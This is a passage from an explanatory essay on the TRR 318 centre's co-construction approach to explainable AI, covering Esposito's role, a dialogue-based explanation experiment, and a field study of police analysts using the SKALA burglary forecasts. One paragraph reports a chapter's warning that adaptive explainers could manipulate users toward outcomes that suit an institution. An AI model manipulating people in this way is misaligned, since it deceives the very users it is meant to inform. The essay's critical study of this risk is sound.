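The centre's researchers have since divided understanding into "enabledness", which is knowing how to do something, and "comprehension", which is knowing how or why it works. The psychologist Heike Buhl illustrates them in the brochure with a light switch. Someone who has learned to press the switch can turn on the light, and they comprehend the system once they learn that the switch closes a circuit. Either kind of understanding can be shallow or deep. In these terms, the bank's figure of 31,000 euros gave the loan applicant enabledness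 but not comprehension. Esposito's criterion does not separate these two needs.

The centre had called for explanation through dialogue. Cimiano said in 2025 that it had examined the language models of the time and found them "interactive" but "not co-constructive", because they made too little use of the context that emerges during a conversation. The second funding phase therefore concentrates on context. Researchers in the centre's project B03 asked people to keep digital diaries of their everyday use of AI. Most participants worked out what they needed for themselves, which suggests that many users don't want a formal explanation at all.

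Rohlfing also edited a book on this approach with four colleagues, two of them from the centre. The book grew out of a 2023 meeting at Shonan in Japan, according to TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*. In *Social explainable AI* (2026), Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues define social XAI as systems that adapt an explanation step by step while interacting with the user. They ask designers to attend to the patterns and roles that people bring to a conversation, to build on each partner's contributions, and to use several channels, such as speech and images.

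A system that adapts to its user may also become better at misleading her. In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, a chapter in the same book, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) warn that the social character of such systems brings its own risks, though they also expect skilful users with a "healthy distrust" to benefit from it. The warning applies to the formal model, because an explainer that tracks what the job-seeker believes, and has a target for what she should believe, could use the same procedure to talk her into a course that suits the office.

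### How far did Esposito shape the framework?

Esposito co-wrote the framework and co-leads B01, one of the projects in the research area on social practice. The DFG's description of B01 contrasts the project's co-construction approach with "current models of algorithmic transparency", a distinction close to her own position.

Esposito and Tobias Matzner, a media theorist at Paderborn, organised the centre's first conference, "Explaining Machines", in Bielefeld in June 2022. *Menschen erklären Maschinen, die sich selbst erklären* ("People Explain Machines That Explain Themselves"), a Bielefeld University press release (Heeren, 2022), announced ten short talks, with speakers from law, philosophy, media studies and sociology. In the release, Esposito said the conference title was deliberately ambiguous, since it could refer to machines explaining themselves or to people explaining machines.

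The *Sociologica* symposium consists of five articles from the conference, including Esposito's and Weinberger's. In another, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt asked how a legal justification of an automated decision differs from a technical explanation. In her introduction, Esposito quotes the conference announcement, according to which co-construction is the main difference between the centre and researchers who try to make the inner workings of AI more transparent.

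This contrast was not new in 2022, however. Rohlfing drew it in the same press release, and she and her colleagues had already criticised the idea that disclosure produces understanding when they set out the framework. They submitted that paper in March 2020, more than two and a half years before Esposito submitted her article to *Sociologica*. In the article, she cites the framework as an example of research that aims at communication between user and algorithm. Esposito had published her theory of artificial communication in 2017, so she could have brought it into the group's discussions, but the dates rule out the *Sociologica* article as a source.

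The framework's reference list contains 89 works, none by Luhmann or Esposito. It includes work by eight of her co-authors but none by Cimiano, the paper's second author, so a missing citation does not prove that someone contributed little. The list is better evidence of where the main concepts came from. Monitoring comes from the psychology of dialogue, and scaffolding from developmental psychology, which is close to Rohlfing's research on how children learn language. The account of practices relies largely on German linguists, including Morek. The authors name a 2020 article by Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach on interactive explanation as their starting point. Sokol later wrote the paper with Keenan that applies Luhmann to XAI.

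Other members of the centre also argued for a social view. The framework cites an earlier study by Matzner and others on whether making people responsible for protecting their own data empowers or burdens them. In the press release, Matzner said that explanations must involve people in different social positions, from doctors to pensioners and schoolchildren. He also co-wrote *(De)Coding Social Practice in the Field of XAI* (Finke, Horwath and colleagues, 2022), whose full title mentions both social practice and co-construction. Esposito is not among its four authors.

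Her name is also missing from some of the centre's later work on these concepts. She is not one of the five editors of the 2026 book, and Rohlfing, Vollmer and Grimminger wrote *Practices*, its chapter on how an explaining practice becomes established. Paderborn University's publication list for B01, *Ein dialogbasierter Ansatz zur Erklärung von Modellen des maschinellen Lernens*, includes both of her *Sociologica* texts, as well as a 2025 preprint by twelve other researchers on whether language models co-construct explanations. Authorship cannot show whether her ideas influenced these works, but it gives no reason to treat her as the main theorist of co-construction.

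Esposito helped to formulate the framework, grounded the centre's criticism of transparency in sociological theory, and brought scholars from other fields into the debate. Her most direct opportunity to apply her ideas has been in the sociological half of B01.

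## What the project's experiment and police field study found

Many researchers have proposed systems that explain AI through dialogue, but few have checked whether users understand the model better afterwards. Mindlin, Beer and colleagues (2025) screened 1,339 publications on such systems for their review, *Beyond one-shot explanations*, and kept 15. Esposito is one of the review's seven authors. Twelve of the 15 were about people who use a model's predictions, and twelve dealt with questions about why a model had made a particular prediction. None of the systems could recognise when a question rested on a false assumption, as the job-seeker's question about nurses did.

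Researchers who evaluated these systems mostly asked users for their opinions. Only one study, by Sklar and Azhar, set an objective task. People played a treasure-hunt game with a robot that could explain its decisions, and the explanations did not significantly improve their performance. The review also describes Douglas Walton's theory of explanatory dialogue, in which a dialogue succeeds if one person conveys their understanding to the other and the explanation is true. Esposito's criterion does not require the explanation to be true.

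### Asking questions or reading a report

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tried to measure understanding directly in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*. The study comes from the computer scientists' half of B01, and Esposito is not an author. In April 2023, the researchers recruited 200 people online to learn about a model that uses facts such as age, occupation and investments to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees.

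Participants first guessed the model's predictions for a set of people without help. In the learning phase, they guessed the prediction for a new person, saw the model's actual prediction and received explanations of it. The researchers then changed a few facts about that person, and participants guessed again. Finally, participants guessed the predictions for the people from the first phase a second time, again without help.

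The two groups differed only in how they received the explanations. One group read a report that contained all the answers at once. The other clicked on questions in a list, and the answers appeared in a chat window. This second group could ask which attributes mattered most, what would have to change for the model's prediction to change, or what would happen if a single attribute changed.

The analysis covered 107 people, 54 who read the report and 53 who chose questions. The question group predicted the model better in the final test, with U = 1002.99 and p = 0.004. (Both figures are averages over 100 runs of the scoring method, which allows for some cases being harder than others.)

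U comes from comparing every member of one group with every member of the other, which gives 53 × 54 = 2,862 pairs. If the format made no difference, each group would win about half of them, or 1,431. Counting ties as half, the report readers won about 1,003 and the question group won the other 1,859. A random member of the question group therefore had roughly a 65 per cent chance of outscoring a random report reader, which is a moderate advantage. Before the explanations, U was about 1,329 and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.27).

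The question group did not feel they understood the model better, and they were no more confident in their final predictions. The groups' test results also did not differ significantly during the learning phase. The advantage appeared only at the end, when participants had to work without explanations.

Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 members of the question group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions overall, and more about single attributes. They typically began by asking about the most important attributes, then asked what would happen if one of them changed. Yet both sets rated the answers to this last question least useful. The comparison can't show that the questions caused the improvement, because keener participants may both ask more and learn more. But it is a reason to be wary of choosing explanations by how much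 users like them.

### How far the result extends

The researchers excluded 93 of their 200 recruits for reasons that included not finishing, finishing suspiciously fast and failing the attention checks. They also excluded anyone who justified an answer in the final test by citing "Work Life Balance", a random attribute they had added, which the explanations always presented as the least important.

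That last rule is a problem because it depends on what people did after seeing the explanations. Someone who cited the random attribute may have been inattentive or may have misunderstood the explanations. If one format confused more people, the rule removed some of that format's failures from the comparison. The final groups were almost equal in size, but the paper does not report how many people each rule removed from each group, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

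The experiment also tested only a simple kind of dialogue. Participants could not type their own questions, and the system neither monitored their understanding nor adapted its answers. The experiment therefore supports letting people choose what to ask, but it doesn't test co-construction in the centre's full sense. Mindlin and colleagues leave open whether the question group did better because choosing made them think or because they received less information at a time.

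Most participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or lower, and they had no personal stake in the predictions. The material was also easier than much of what professionals face. In an earlier trial with 80 computer science students, the researchers had used diabetes data. The students struggled with the medical terms and could not remember the numerical thresholds, so the researchers switched to mostly categorical data. The DFG entry for B01 states that dialogue-based explanations "significantly enhance users' understanding" but does not mention these limits.

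For Esposito's theory, the measure may matter more than the result. People can respond sensibly to a false explanation, but it will often lead them to make wrong predictions. In the loan example, an applicant who wrongly believed that the bank counted missed payments would expect it to refuse some people it accepts. Asking people to predict outputs is a practical way to test whether they have learned something true about a model from an explanation, and it does not require inspecting the model's inner workings.

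### Forecasts in police organisations

Esposito had studied police forecasting before B01 took it up. Egbert and Heimstädt write in *Predictive Policing* that their research on the subject was part of her project "The Future of Prediction". *Vorhersagen und Entscheiden* ("Predicting and Deciding"), an article by Egbert, Esposito and Heimstädt (2021), examines how forecasts affect decisions inside police forces and compares two German systems for forecasting burglaries.

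PRECOBS relies on one theory, that professional burglars soon strike again near a successful burglary because they know the risks and likely rewards there. It looks for signs of a professional, such as a drilled window, and treats a smashed window as a sign of an amateur. Police officers already worked with that theory, so they could understand the forecasts.

The State Office for Criminal Investigations in North Rhine-Westphalia developed SKALA between 2015 and 2018. SKALA draws on seven theories and about 15 million police records. The office also bought data on residents, buildings, transport links and purchasing power. One variable identifies couples with two incomes and no children, whose homes are likely to be empty during the day. Egbert and colleagues expected officers to regularly struggle to understand SKALA's forecasts.

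They call a forecast understandable if the people who pass it on and act on it can get the impression that they know enough about its reasons and criteria. This definition anticipates Esposito's later criterion for explanations and has the same weakness, because an impression can be wrong. Their examples show what may happen when people supply what a forecast leaves out. PRECOBS forecasts only a place and a period, but some patrol officers took its forecasts as a reason to watch for Eastern Europeans. In the Netherlands, intelligence officers translated opaque forecasts for local police chiefs without knowing how the software had produced them. According to a study by Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, these officers eventually replaced the forecasts with their own, so communication continued but no longer conveyed what the software had predicted.

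Egbert and colleagues also explain why the grounds of a forecast matter legally. Police investigating crimes follow "if-then" rules, which allow them to act only if a specified condition holds, while police trying to prevent crime pursue a goal and may use any means the law does not forbid. Egbert and colleagues argue that forecasts blur this distinction, most clearly when they name individuals, as a list used by the Chicago police did. A forecast for a single street can have a similar effect if officers focus on one person there.

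### Four analysts and a stand-in model

The sociologists and computer scientists of B01 worked together on a field study with the SKALA team. Beer, Mindlin and colleagues presented preliminary results in July 2025 in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*. Esposito is one of the eight authors, and four others work for the State Office that runs SKALA.

Around Monday each week, SKALA estimates the risk of burglary for each residential quarter and shares its forecasts with regional police agencies. An analyst in each agency evaluates the forecasts and forwards them to operational units, and patrol officers may then spend more time in the areas at risk. SKALA offers no automated explanations. The researchers adapted the question-and-answer tool from the experiment and gave it to four analysts in three police units.

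For compliance reasons, the researchers could not use SKALA's own model, a random forest, so they trained a surrogate on past data and SKALA's classifications. They reduced 120 features to the 10 with the strongest statistical relation to the result. These generally described how many past offences had occurred within a certain distance and period, how concentrated they were, how the pattern varied and how much time lay between them. The researchers also merged SKALA's two risk levels into one because the higher level was so rare.

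The surrogate matched SKALA poorly. In some regions it had a recall of 0.25 and a precision of about 0.63, so for every 100 quarters SKALA marked, the surrogate found 25 and added about 15 that SKALA had not marked. In other regions recall was 0.51 and precision 0.22, so it found 51 and added about 180. Beer and colleagues considered this acceptable for studying how analysts respond to an explanation tool, but the surrogate would be too inaccurate for telling an analyst why SKALA had marked a particular quarter.

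In early 2025, one of the researchers sat beside the analysts as they processed the weekly forecasts, then interviewed them. A few weeks later, each analyst tried the tool for about an hour. They received a short introduction to the interface but no set task, and another interview followed.

### "Too scientific"

The analysts liked the tool overall. It gave them information they had not been able to see before, such as the number of crimes in an area, and two of them said it improved their understanding of SKALA's model. Two thought it could help newcomers. But three said they would still have to take some difficulties to the SKALA team, and one could not connect the tool's answers with their own idea of how SKALA worked. Analysts also wanted to know why SKALA had not marked a certain area, or when burglaries were likely, but the tool could not show this.

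To find where understanding failed, Beer and colleagues selected 58 passages in which analysts had or described difficulty with the tool. They identified two mismatches. The first was in language, because analysts think about places and people while the model processes statistical summaries of offences. The second was in relevance, because analysts distinguished what was merely interesting from what they needed for their work. One analyst wanted factors that would mean something to patrol officers, such as the season. The two mismatches overlap, since an analyst who calls an answer too scientific may also mean that it is a matter for the SKALA team.

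Some analysts also struggled with counterfactual explanations even when the wording was not the problem. This is awkward for B01, because its planned dialogue was to focus on counterfactual questions, according to the DFG's description of the project's first phase. Knowing what would have changed a forecast may give analysts little to act on, because they cannot change how many burglaries took place last month, whereas a loan applicant can try to earn more.

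### Uncertainty absorption

An explanation can also disturb how an organisation divides its work, a problem that better wording would not solve. Police forces rely on the same uncertainty absorption that Esposito had described in courts. One unit decides on incomplete information and takes responsibility for the decision, so the next unit can treat it as settled.

SKALA turns uncertain evidence into a marked quarter on a map, which an analyst can forward without reconsidering the evidence. If the tool also showed that the mark depends mainly on three burglaries within a small radius, the analyst would have to decide whether three are enough. If the analyst then held the forecast back and a burglary followed, it would no longer be clear who should be held responsible for the mistake.

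Beer and colleagues conclude that the tool exposed analysts to uncertainty that the model had previously absorbed. The study included only four analysts in one state, so it is unclear how common this is, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever one unit acts on another's predictions.

The finding complicates Esposito's view that explanations give users control, because control means more work and responsibility, which the analysts' current role may not allow for. It also complicates the field study's aim of making officers more confident in acting on forecasts, since an honest explanation of a weak forecast should make them less confident.

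### The story about purchasing power

One analyst's ideal explanation would be that a quarter was unimportant because its residents had low purchasing power, and that burglars left them alone because "they can't afford watches". The analyst could understand this and use it at work, so it would meet Esposito's criterion.

But purchasing power is not among the kinds of feature that Beer and colleagues list for the surrogate. If the tool had presented this story, it would probably have been wrong about the model it was explaining. The story might have been partly true of SKALA's own model, which produces the forecasts, because the version documented in 2018 used purchasing-power data. That model may have changed since then, and the field study gives no way to check.

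If a quarter has a low score because few burglaries have happened there lately, two new burglaries could raise the score within a week. An analyst who believed that poverty protected the quarter would not expect this and might dismiss the warning. The experiment's prediction test could have revealed such a mistake, but the field study did not include a test of this kind.

People may also accept an explanation because it is familiar, even when it is inaccurate. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that police officers trusted an AI system's recommendations only when these confirmed their own judgement, and that adding explanations did not change this (summarised in ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police*, 2023). The four analysts in North Rhine-Westphalia generally regarded the tool's explanations as accurate, although the surrogate model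 that generated them often produced different results from SKALA.

The analysts may be able to get an explanation that is both true and understandable to them. Most of the surrogate's features describe how close together burglaries were in space and time, which PRECOBS also uses. A tool could display a message that several burglaries had happened near each other within a few days and that burglars often return. This message would keep to the surrogate's features and use an idea that police already know, but the researchers did not test such wording.

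Beer and colleagues say the validity of their results depends on how faithfully the surrogate captures the real model. They think it is faithful enough to show that the features are hard to understand, but perhaps not enough to support the findings on counterfactuals. A counterfactual depends on a model's exact boundary between risk and no risk, and two models that often disagree have different boundaries. Esposito, as a co-author, thus accepted a requirement of faithfulness for the study's findings that her 2022 article does not impose on explanations. The reason for the requirement applies to explanations too, since an analyst who asks about SKALA needs an answer that is true of SKALA.

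### Plans to 2029

B01's second phase runs until June 2029. According to the DFG, the project will study explanations within organisations, including their structures, roles and styles of communication. It will also build a modular dialogue system in which several software agents share the work so that it can monitor users more closely and adapt its explanations to them. *Towards Co-Constructed Explanations* (Mindlin, Booshehri and Cimiano, 2025) presented a multi-agent system for adaptive explanations before the phase began.

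Closer monitoring could reduce the language mismatch. If a system detected that an analyst was having trouble with a statistic, it could restate the statistic as a pattern of repeated burglaries. But it might also detect that the analyst responds best to explanations based on purchasing power. To check whether such an explanation is true, the system would need access to SKALA's own model, or to a surrogate that matches it far better than the one in the field study.
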